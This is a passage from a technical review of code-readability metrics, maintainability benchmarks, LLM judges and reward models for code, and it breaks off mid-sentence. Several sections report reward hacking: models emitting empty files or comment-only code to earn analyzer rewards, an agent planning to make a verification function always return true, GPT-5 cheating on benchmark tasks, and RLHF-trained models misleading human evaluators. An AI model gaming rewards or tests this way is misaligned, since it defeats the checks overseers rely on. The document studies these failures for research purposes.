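A model fitted to human ratings could in principle pick up qualities that a fixed formula misses. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) tested four such models on AI-written code. Posnett's model uses line count, Halstead volume and a measure of how varied the tokens are. Dorn's adds visual patterns and alignment, and Scalabrino's has 104 features, including the words in names and comments. Mi's is a neural network that learns its own features. The studies that introduced these models reported accuracies of roughly 80 to 85 per cent, mostly on human-written code.

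For the test, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo wrote 120 Java programs of up to 50 lines, and 390 programmers each judged whether about seven of them were readable. The researchers labelled each program by majority vote and dropped the 11 without a clear majority. That left 93 readable programs and 16 unreadable ones.

With labels this uneven, a model that called every program readable would be right 85 per cent of the time. Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Scalabrino's model reached 0.325, Mi's 0.033, Posnett's −0.036 and Dorn's −0.038. Posnett's model called 118 of the 120 programs readable, so it could hardly distinguish readable programs from unreadable ones.

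The programmers did not agree much with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.14 overall and 0.16 among advanced developers. A readability model can't reliably predict the majority label when different raters might have produced a different majority, and 16 unreadable programs are a small sample. Even so, three of the four models did too poorly to be used as a training signal for this kind of code.

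Before the survey, the researchers asked 15 Java developers to compare programs and explain what made some easier to read. The developers mentioned code structure 30 times, style 15 times and naming 14 times. They mentioned familiar patterns, which determine whether version A is easy to read, 9 times, and code length only 7 times.

### Changing the requirements

Another way to measure maintainability is to change a program's requirements and see how hard it is to modify the code correctly. The earlier example of treating "Apple" and "apple" as duplicates was a small test of this kind. Version B was easier to change correctly, even though its index was 20 points lower.

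Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, built a benchmark on this idea. They define the maintenance cost of a program C₀ as the expected effort of all its future changes, with later changes counting for less. Since nobody can list every future change, they estimate it from N possible next changes:

cost(C₀) ≈ (1/N) × sum of effort(C₀ → C₁).

The MaintainBench benchmark has more than 500 Python tasks. Each takes an existing programming problem and extends its function, changes its inputs or outputs, requires a different data structure, or adds error handling. The system under test first solves the original problem. A fixed model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, then adapts that solution to the new requirement. The main metric is the chance that at least one of five adapted versions passes the new tests. The benchmark also records how many lines each adaptation changes.

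The next table compares GPT-4o-mini on its own with MapCoder and MaintainCoder, two systems that coordinate several calls to it. MapCoder is designed to produce correct solutions. MaintainCoder, which Wang and colleagues developed, plans a program's structure before writing it. CodeContests and xCodeEval are sets of competition problems.

| Problems and system | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Passes after the change | Lines changed | Lines changed, relative |
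|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests: GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% | 16.6 | 90.1% |
| CodeContests: MapCoder | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% | 19.0 | 47.5% |
| CodeContests: MaintainCoder | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% | 17.4 | 23.2% |
| xCodeEval: GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 6.44 | 23.4% | 18.6 | 81.5% |
| xCodeEval: MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.15 | 15.6% | 21.2 | 43.2% |
| xCodeEval: MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.72 | 27.3% | 19.8 | 21.6% |

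On both sets, MapCoder's code was more maintainable than GPT-4o-mini's according to the Maintainability Index and less maintainable according to cyclomatic complexity. When the requirements changed, MapCoder's code did about as well as GPT-4o-mini's on CodeContests and clearly worse on xCodeEval, so neither metric matched the results on both sets. On CodeContests, MapCoder and MaintainCoder had almost the same Maintainability Index, but the rates at which their code survived the change differed by nearly 8 points.

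Wang and colleagues conclude that their dynamic measures are more consistent than the static ones. This holds better for the pass rate than for the percentage of lines changed. MaintainCoder's programs needed about as many changed lines as the others, and their percentage is much lower mainly because the programs are longer. Dividing the average number of changed lines by the average percentage gives a rough original length on CodeContests of 75 lines for MaintainCoder and 18 for GPT-4o-mini. Adding unused lines to a program would also lower the percentage. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because restructuring often adds lines while making later work easier. That is a fair objection to the absolute count, but the percentage still depends on program size.

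The pass rate has no such link to length, but it does depend on whether the original program was correct. On xCodeEval, MaintainCoder solved 57 per cent of the original problems and GPT-4o-mini 46 per cent, a wider gap than the one after the change. On APPS, a third set of problems, the gap grew from 4 points before the change to 15 after it, which is better evidence that the structure of the code helped. The test also measures how easily a language model can modify the code, and people may find different code easy to modify. SlopCodeBench, which also measures verbosity and structural decay, extends the same idea to a series of changes.

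### Grading against a maintainer's rubric

FrontierCode replaces general formulas with criteria written for each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The repositories' maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a change would need for them to accept it. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

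The criteria cover six areas:

- whether the change solves the problem
- whether it breaks existing behaviour
- whether it passes the project's build and style checks
- whether the agent's new tests are meaningful
- whether the change stays within its proper scope
- whether the code is readable, well designed and consistent with the project

Programs check most of these areas. For example, the benchmark tests whether a new test is meaningful by running it on the original code, where it should fail. A language model grades the last area against written instructions, so that part has the weaknesses of model judges.

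The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop the change from being accepted, and as a non-blocker if not. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

The rubric lets the maintainer cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files for a given task. If the limit is 100 changed lines, a solution with 300 fails, but one with 40 gets no bonus over one with 90. Under the Maintainability Index or a length penalty, by contrast, every deleted line improves the score.

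One published task is to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a project. The maintainer required each multi-line warning to go through a single call. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and wrote the rest directly to standard error. Both versions print the same text, but if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the remaining lines would still go to standard error. Checking the maintainer's requirement can catch this difference, but structural metrics would barely distinguish the two versions because they have no branches and are about equally long.

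To test their rubrics, the maintainers also wrote bad solutions designed to pass, unusual but valid solutions that should not fail, and four solutions of different quality to check that the scores varied. Lu and colleagues report 81 per cent fewer misclassified solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that relies on tests. They don't report how often a second maintainer would choose the same blockers, which matters because the Java programmers agreed so little.

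At FrontierCode's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3 per cent. This score mixes correctness with quality, since a solution that fails its functional tests also scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the updated scoring, which still averages five runs but gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online.

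### Changing the size to improve the score

Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward that combines test results and the Maintainability Index. If no test calls the duplicate-removing function with `None`, deleting the `None` check from version B raises the index from 61 to 64 without failing any tests. Compressing the remaining loop raises it to 74. Both changes shorten the code, but the first removes a safeguard and the second makes the code harder to read.

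Radon's version of the same index rewards adding comments. It adds 50 × sin(√(2.4C)) inside the brackets of the formula, where C is the percentage of comment lines converted to radians. This bonus is worth about 18 points on the final scale when 10 per cent of the lines are comments, and it grows until they reach about 59 per cent. A comment that repeats the code counts as much as one that explains it. A model can also lower its warnings per line by padding its code with harmless lines, while writing less code usually lowers the total number of warnings.

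Training can magnify these effects, just as it can magnify a human preference for length. If a metric varies among a model's sampled programs mostly because of their size, then training the model to raise the metric will mostly change the size of its programs. Kadam mentions an extreme case in which deleted code received a perfect maintainability score. A later section covers how models exploit metrics during training.

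Holding size fixed would remove the shortcut, but the Java results suggest it might also remove most of the signal. Rubrics like FrontierCode's keep more of the signal, but they take over 40 hours per task, which is too long for most training sets. Kadam recommends combining easily computed metrics with tests, calibrated model judges and human review of a sample, and keeping at least one measure of each quality out of training. For a model trained on the Maintainability Index, that measure could be a change in requirements like the one for "Apple" and "apple".

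## Tests of model judges and reward models on code

Language models grade programs far faster than people and, unlike the Maintainability Index, can take account of names, idioms and the content of comments. They can supply training preferences as judges that write a verdict or as reward models. If they favour longer or more heavily commented code, the trained model may learn to write it.

The basic test for this bias is to edit a program without changing what it does and check whether the score changes. In version B of the duplicate-removing function, for example, a researcher could rename `seen` to `s`, delete the docstring or insert an unused function. B would still return the same lists, so a judge of correctness should give the same verdict. A lower readability score may be justified when the docstring is deleted, so a test of a readability judge needs human ratings for comparison.

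Scores can also change without any edit. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), nine language models scored code for readability, and scores varied from run to run in between 9 and 15 per cent of the tests. An edit is evidence of bias only if it changes scores more than repeated runs do.

### Six edits to contest programs

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge whether code is correct. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution, and removed all comments from the code. Six language models read each problem with one solution, reasoned step by step, and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The models could not run the code and had no reference solution.

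Four of the edits added comments: the words "correct code", a claim that an expert wrote the program, a claim that a beginner wrote it, or two or three false descriptions of what it does. Another edit replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and the last inserted a function that the program never calls. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of Python programs that four of the judges called correct, averaged over right and wrong solutions:

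| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +9.8 | +10.1 | +17.0 | +29.9 |
| Expert author | +1.1 | +2.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Beginner author | −6.5 | −4.0 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| False descriptions | −21.8 | −12.0 | −10.2 | −17.0 |
| Random 24-letter names | +5.2 | +8.2 | +10.3 | +1.3 |
| One unused function | −5.6 | +4.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

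The two-word label raised the share of correct programs that Llama accepted from 49 to 83 per cent, but it also raised the share of incorrect programs it accepted from 17 to 42 per cent. Results in the other four languages were similar. In every language, false descriptions lowered the share of correct programs that judges accepted. The beginner comment made judges stricter in 95 per cent of cases.

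Added comments raised or lowered the judges' verdicts depending on what they said about the code. None of the comments was an ordinary docstring or an accurate explanation of a step, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate documentation makes a judge more favourable. It does show a risk for training, because a language model rewarded by one of these judges could raise its score by writing the two words "correct code" at the top of every program.

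### When the program itself gets longer

The unused function made the average Python program about 64 per cent longer, yet the judges didn't agree on whether this made it better or worse. Moon and colleagues suggest that the extra length may have counted in the program's favour while the pointless function raised doubts about its coherence. They then inserted more functions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the only judge:

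| Unused functions | Average length of right programs (characters) | Right programs called correct | Wrong programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

With eight unused functions added, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong programs. It still distinguished correct programs from wrong ones, but less well, as the gap between the last two columns shrank from 43 points to 36. If every candidate had the same padding, most of the added leniency would cancel out. But during training some candidates have more padding than others, and a judge like this one would favour those with more.

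This is unusually direct evidence of a preference for longer code, because the answer contains no explanation outside the program. But it comes from one judge, released in early 2025, and one programming language. The unused functions came from correct contest solutions, so the judge may have responded to competent-looking code as well as to length. Padding the programs with obviously useless lines would help separate the two effects.

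Variable names had a similar effect without adding any lines. Compared with the original, meaningful names, random one-letter names made Gemini stricter, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and more so the longer they were. A person would probably find a program full of names like `zhVMfD` harder to follow, so in this case the judge's preference for longer names favored less readable code.

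Moon and colleagues also had the judge write test cases and reason through them, without running them, before giving its verdict. Across the six edits, the average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on right ones. The "correct code" label still raised acceptance by 7 and 8 points, and accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent. Running the tests would remove much of the problem for judgments of correctness, but readability has no such test.

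Many preference datasets require a judge to choose between two programs rather than assess one. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests 26 models on 5,352 pairs from code generation, code repair and unit test writing. On code generation, every judge in its comparison was substantially less accurate than on earlier benchmarks. The order of the programs can also affect the choice. In the study of subjective preferences, Qwen3-8B's choices changed whenever the options were swapped. If a dataset put the longer program first in most pairs, a judge that favours the first option would appear to favour length. A simple precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and discard it if the winner changes.

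### Readability scores and human ratings

A model judge's readability scores have to be checked against people's. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 code snippets that people had already rated. Ten language models scored every snippet under many combinations of prompts and settings, producing 1.4 million scores. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Scalabrino's readability model, the best of the four learned models in the test on ChatGPT's programs, did slightly better in Java, at 0.31.

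The language models also called 65 per cent of snippets readable, compared with 44 per cent for human raters. Raising every program's score by the same amount would not affect preference training, which depends only on the difference between two scores. The near-zero correlation in Python is more serious, because it means the scores carried almost no information about which programs people found easier to read.

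The models' written reasons mostly concerned features that are easy to see. Comments made up 24 per cent of the features they mentioned and naming 23 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for complexity and 8 per cent for clarity, even though the standard prompt had listed all four. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score, but they suggest that adding comments would be an easy way to raise the score.

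Ouédraogo and colleagues then gave the models more specific criteria, including flat structure and "concise and readable" code as opposed to unnecessarily long code. The average difference between the models' scores and people's on the five-point scale hardly changed, at 0.98 before and 1.00 after. It fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for Java unit tests and rose slightly for other Java code. The models' explanations changed much more. *From Metrics to Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the same project, reports that the share of explanations mentioning the structure of Java tests rose from 15 to 94 per cent.

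Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-analysed 124 of the Java snippets, each rated by nine computer science students. The students' overall agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.23. A judge's score is usually compared with the median of all the ratings, which is less noisy than one person's rating, so He and colleagues built a matching human baseline by comparing each student with the median of the other eight. This gave an alpha of 0.40.

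Mistral Large, the best commercial model in the original study, reached 0.28, which was not reliably below the human baseline. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached 0.18, 0.19 and 0.17, all significantly below that baseline. Two systems that combine several assessments from GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.52 and 0.46, about as good as a held-out student. Combining assessments may therefore help with readability, but the same systems did not consistently beat single models on the other tasks that He and colleagues tested. The raters were students, and experienced developers might agree more or less with each other or with the models.

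### Longer explanations of the code

Mittal and colleagues found that model judges in chat-based coding favoured longer explanations of code, although people preferred shorter ones, as noted earlier. If a developer used such a judge to label replies for preference training, the trained model could learn to write longer explanations than its users want. This result is about explanations and does not show that judges prefer longer programs.

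Other evidence suggests that judges and people also disagree about whether a description of code is concise. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) collected ratings of code summaries, which are short descriptions of what a function does. Its human raters agreed moderately on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.58 for Java and 0.57 for Python. He and colleagues used these data to compare newer judges with people:

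| Rater of conciseness | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out person | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.5's agreement with people on the Java summaries was no better than chance. Alpha, the measure of agreement, also falls when a judge orders the summaries correctly but grades them all more strictly or leniently than people do, so these figures don't show whether the judges favored longer text. A direct test would keep the program fixed and vary only the text around it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses this design, attaching a long self-justifying note to one of two candidates.

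### Preference pairs from real code changes

Programmers also leave a record of their preferences when they revise code. Paul and colleagues used such revisions to train Themis, a family of code reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If the message describing a commit (a recorded change to a project) gives one purpose, such as simplifying a function, the version after the change can serve as the preferred program and the version before it as the rejected one.

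To find these pairs, the researchers searched public GitHub projects for commits that changed a single file. They drew up search terms for five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. Terms for the last included "simplify", "dead code" and "split function". They then used the matches to train classifiers that found more commits of each kind. To make sure other people had accepted the change, they kept only commits that belonged to a merged pull request and that nobody had later reverted. They also limited the search to projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.

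Several language models then rated each change from 1 to 5 for how much it improved the code on the criterion, and the researchers dropped changes with several purposes or no clear one. A language model then wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer. For example, if a programmer had replaced version B with version A in a commit called "simplify remove_duplicates", the request would be for code that removes duplicates, and A would be labeled as the better answer.

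A merged change is stronger evidence of a considered preference than a vote cast in seven seconds. It still doesn't show why the reviewers accepted the change, or whether they would have preferred a third version.

The training set has more than 350,000 pairs of programs, about 127,000 of them from commits. The benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages. Of these, 1,499 test readability and maintainability, and all but 128 of those 1,499 came from commits. The training and benchmark commits came from different projects and periods.

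Paul and colleagues do not report whether the preferred versions in the style pairs are shorter or longer than the rejected ones. The search terms could lead to either, since removing dead code or duplication usually shortens a program, while splitting a function or choosing more descriptive names usually lengthens it. The instruction that defines readability for the reward model mentions clear names, consistent formatting, modular code and "comments and documentation where necessary". It doesn't mention brevity, so a high readability score doesn't show that code is concise.

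### The training loss

Themis trains first on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on the code pairs. The first set includes votes from LMArena and some of the general and STEM choices in HelpSteer3, in which the preferred replies tended to be longer. These two sources could introduce a preference for length, but they make up less than a tenth of the set.

Both stages use the same loss. For a preferred program W and a rejected program V,

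loss = −ln sigmoid(r(W) − r(V)) − λ ln p(W) + μ(r(W) + r(V))².

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section.

In the second term, p(W) is the probability that the underlying language model assigns to the preferred program. This term trains the model to keep predicting good code while it learns to score programs, which discourages its internal representations from changing in ways that fit only the preference pairs. The term's weight, λ, is 0.25 in the code stage.

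The third term keeps scores near zero. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give the same Bradley-Terry loss as 11.2 and 10.4, but with μ at 0.001, the penalty is 0.003 for the first pair and 0.47 for the second. The paper's formula gives this term the opposite sign, but the text describes it as a regularizer. Raising μ to 0.1 or 0.5 compressed the scores too much and made the reward model less accurate.

None of these terms corrects for length, so the reward model can still learn any difference in length between the preferred and rejected programs.

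### Accuracy on style

A reward model is accurate on a pair if it gives the preferred version the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares some of the models tested:

| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 32B | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Themis 8B | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Themis 0.6B | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Athene 70B | 87.7% | 75.5% |
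| Skywork V2 8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| AceCodeRM 32B | 73.7% | 46.4% |

The general reward models Athene and Skywork do much better on correctness than on style. AceCodeRM, which was trained on test results, tends to favour the version that programmers replaced. This is unlikely to be due to luck, because random guessing on 1,499 pairs would rarely score more than 2.5 points from 50 per cent. Training on correctness doesn't always have this effect, since CodeScaler also learned from pairs labelled by tests and did nearly as well on style as the best general models.

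Several models that write their scores as text did even worse, with one at 12 per cent. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the scores being too coarse. A model that grades in whole numbers will often give two similar programs the same grade, and ties probably count as misses.

The smallest Themis model beat general models more than 100 times its size on style. Part of this advantage may come from the data, because the same procedure produced the training commits and most of the benchmark's style pairs. Themis could therefore have learned what the procedure's search terms and filters tend to select, as well as what programmers value. An independent set of style choices, such as the experts' ratings of comments and modularity, would be a harder test.

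The 8-billion-parameter model judged style pairs more accurately when the prompt named readability alone (86.1 per cent) than when it listed every criterion (82.5 per cent). During training, 65 per cent of the examples came with an instruction describing one criterion, 20 per cent with a list of all of them and 15 per cent with no instruction. A version that Paul and colleagues trained without any of these instructions reached 82.1 per cent on the style pairs. The gain from naming one criterion makes sense because "better" is ambiguous when one program is faster and the other is easier to read.

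Variety in the training pairs made a larger difference. A model trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1 per cent on readability, 15 points below the full model, though it also had far fewer training examples. A model trained only on correctness pairs scored 62.3 per cent, so preferences about correctness carried over only weakly to style.

Paul and colleagues also tested robustness. One test used pairs of right and wrong programs altered to fool a judge. On the Python pairs, the largest Themis model chose correctly 83 per cent of the time and Athene 70B only 54 per cent, close to chance. CodeScaler 8B scored 75.4 per cent, slightly above the 74.5 per cent of the Themis model of the same size. In another test, reward models ranked 40 model-written solutions to each contest problem. In Python, the median rank correlation with the solutions' test results was 0.50 for the largest Themis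 model and 0.13 for Athene 70B.

Both tests concern correctness. Neither shows whether redundant comments, unused functions or long meaningless names would raise Themis's readability score.

### From fixed pairs to training

Accuracy on fixed pairs is most useful for ruling out reward models. A reward model that scores the worse-styled program higher more than half the time is unsuitable for teaching style. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because it measures only which program scored higher, not by how much, and only for programs that already exist.

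Suppose a reward model judges readability well but also adds 0.1 for every comment, useful or not. In a benchmark of real commits, the two versions might typically differ by one or two comments and by 1.0 in the rest of the score. The bonus would rarely change the winner, and accuracy could be close to 90 per cent. The same bonus has a much larger effect during training. If the number of comments in a model's programs has a standard deviation of three and doesn't vary with the rest of the score, one standard deviation adds 0.3 to the reward. At β = 0.1, the formula from the theory section predicts a shift of three standard deviations, or nine extra comments per program. The benchmark could not have revealed this problem because it would contain few programs with so many extra comments.

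Paul and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose among reward models, but Lamparth and colleagues proved that it cannot guarantee a good outcome. Paul and colleagues did not train a code-writing model against Themis, so its effect on program length is unknown.

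Two checks would take little work. One is to apply Moon and colleagues' edits to the preferred programs and see whether padding raises their readability scores. The other is to split the 1,499 style pairs by whether the preferred version is longer or shorter. If always picking the shorter version were right for 70 per cent of the pairs, for instance, an accuracy of 75 per cent would be much less impressive. A large gap in accuracy between the two groups would show whether the reward model favours longer or shorter code.

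## Experiments that train models to write better code

Several groups have trained models to write better programs, using rewards from model judges, static analyzers or human evaluators. Most report an improvement, but often on the same measure that supplied the reward. The effect on program length is mostly unknown. Judges that reward readability may also reward length, and Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length.

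### Ratings from GPT-3.5

*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) assembled 10,000 programming requests and tagged each with one of five preferences: instruction following, code explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, or coding style. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each request. GPT-3.5 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the tagged preference and gave a reason for the rating.

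The instructions for rating readability are mostly about comments. A program with minimal comments deserves a 2, and a 5 requires comments that are clear, concise and comprehensive. The program itself doesn't have to be short or simple. In one published example, a request for a ternary search, GPT-3.5 gave CodeLlama 13B's answer a 2 because "the code is clear, but the comments are minimal". GPT-4's answer received a 5, partly for comments that compared ternary search with binary search. By this standard, the one-line version A of the duplicate-removing function would probably lose to version B, which has a docstring, even if a reader found A clearer.

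The best-rated answers were slightly longer than the worst-rated ones, counting code and explanation together. Weyssow and colleagues argue that the wide range of lengths in both groups helps prevent a bias towards verbosity. That is doubtful, because in the DPO experiments of Park and colleagues, a small average difference in length was enough to roughly double the length of answers.

Weyssow and colleagues started their training experiment from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, on about 100,000 requests answered by GPT-4. They then applied DPO with 9,500 pairs, each made of the highest- and lowest-rated answers to one request. A judge tested the result by comparing answers to 500 other requests with GPT-4's answers and rating them from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of problems solved at the first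 attempt on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

| Training | Rating by GPT-3.5 | Rating by GPT-4 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised the answers' scores by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 graded them, but by only 0.01 when GPT-4 did. GPT-3.5 had also chosen the training pairs, so the model may have learned little beyond GPT-3.5's preferences.

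It's unclear whether GPT-4 is a better judge than GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers, and their readability ratings were much closer to GPT-3.5's than to GPT-4's. They counted ratings up to two points apart as agreement, which is lenient on a ten-point scale. When asked about correctness, GPT-3.5 rated failing programs about as highly as passing ones, while GPT-4 rated passing programs clearly higher.

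The effect on correctness is clearer. Fine-tuning raised the HumanEval score by 13 points, and DPO then lowered it by 8. The winner in each DPO pair was chosen for qualities such as readability, whether or not the code worked, so this step did nothing to preserve correctness.

### Base models and tuned models

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, asked whether preference training should start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or from a model that its developers have already tuned to follow instructions. They tested both versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

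They trained every model with DPO and, separately, with BoNBoN, a method that teaches a model to imitate best-of-n sampling. BoNBoN trains on the best of several sampled answers and contrasts it with the worst, so that the finished model needs to generate only one. Supervised fine-tuning came first in both cases. GPT-3.5 rated the results from 0 to 10 on the same five preferences as in CodeUltraFeedback:

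| Model | Base | Base + DPO | Base + BoNBoN | Tuned | Tuned + DPO | Tuned + BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

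Sivapiran and Uddin report larger relative gains when training starts from base models, up to 75 per cent. The 75 per cent gain was CodeLlama's, from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10, and supervised fine-tuning alone had already raised its score to 0.77. A tuned model, Llama 3 with DPO, gained the most in points, rising by 1.11. The other tuned models barely changed, except for the tuned CodeLlama, which got worse.

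A separate set of runs trained models for correctness and showed a similar pattern. DPO raised the base Llama 3's HumanEval score from 37 to 53 per cent and lowered the tuned version's from 61 to 56 per cent, though the tuned version still scored higher. Some of the percentages are again based on very few solved problems. For example, the 40 per cent drop in the CodeLlama base model's score was a fall from about five solved problems to three.

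The pairs limit what the study can show about style, because in each one the preferred program passed its tests and the rejected one failed. For the quality data, the researchers changed the prompts to ask for readability, good style and so on, but kept the same kind of pair, so DPO still compared working programs with broken ones. An illustration in the paper comes closer to comparing style. It shows two versions of a function for the longest common prefix that use the same algorithm, and the "unreadable" one is shorter, with single-letter names and statements squeezed onto one line.

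The best training method may also depend on the kind of preference. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* argues that supervised fine-tuning alone suits some code preferences, while others benefit from DPO afterwards. It proposes a method that adjusts the mix of the two automatically.

### Rewards from static analyzers

A code analyzer can supply a reward without any preference data, but a model can earn that reward by writing almost nothing. Yao and colleagues found this while developing REAL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards secure and maintainable code. REAL measures maintainability with MyPy, which checks whether a Python program uses data types consistently. Kadam writes that when the reward covered quality alone, the model learned to emit empty code or comments.

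A file that is empty or contains only comments has no type errors, so it earns the full reward for type checking. REAL therefore adds a reward for passing tests, which such a file can't earn. Kadam reports that all the reinforcement learning methods in the review that avoid collapsing to trivial output combine quality with correctness.

How a developer combines the two rewards also matters. Suppose passing the tests earns one point and having no warnings earns another. An empty file then earns one point, as much as a correct program with a warning. On a problem the model can't yet solve, the empty file scores higher than any real attempt that triggers a warning. If the quality point counts only when the tests pass, the empty file earns zero, but so does every other attempt at an unsolved problem, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

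Passing tests doesn't guarantee decent code either. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true, and a benchmark on which GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of tasks. A program that only stores the expected answers can be short, produce no warnings and earn full reward.

Some models have nevertheless trained on analyzer rewards without collapsing. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on difficult programming problems, using one type of reward per run. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right. The other two are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems solved:

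| Model | Before training | Test reward | Static-check reward | Syntax reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 91.5% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 68.3% | 73.8% | 66.5% |

The static-check reward produced better results than the test reward on three of the four models, although the difference on Seed-Coder was only one problem. It also cut training time by up to half. The syntax reward, which requires only that a program follow the language's grammar, made DiffuCoder much worse. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited a reward that was too easy to satisfy.

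These results don't contradict REAL's. The runs lasted at most 719 steps, and the two studies may have checked for different errors. Ouyang and colleagues also measured only correctness, so their benchmarks don't show whether the static checks made programs cleaner or shorter.

### Approval from human evaluators

Human evaluators can reward bad code too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. On programming problems from the APPS benchmark, RLHF made the model more convincing without making it more accurate. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

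The trained model also wrote less readable programs, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The experiment is older and used models much weaker than today's, but it shows why rewarding human approval is not the same as rewarding readable code. An evaluator who can't follow a program in the time allowed may find no fault in it, but reject a clear program whose mistake is easy to see.

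### Charging for length

A developer who wants shorter programs could reward shortness directly. PG-TD, a method that searches through possible continuations while a model writes code, normally uses test results to guide the search. Kadam mentions a variant that replaces the test reward with a reward for length or comments. This changes which program the search finds but not the model's weights.

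Without a reward for passing tests, an empty program gets the highest length reward, so a length reward has the same weakness as an analyzer reward. The obvious fix is to penalize length only when the program works. For example, a passing program could receive a reward of 1 minus 0.01 for each line, and a failing program 0. A working two-line program then gets 0.98 and a working ten-line program gets 0.90. This difference of 0.08 looks too small to do much harm.

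GRPO can make it much larger. Take a group of four passing programs, two with 2 lines and two with 10. Their rewards average 0.94 and have a standard deviation of 0.04, so their advantages are

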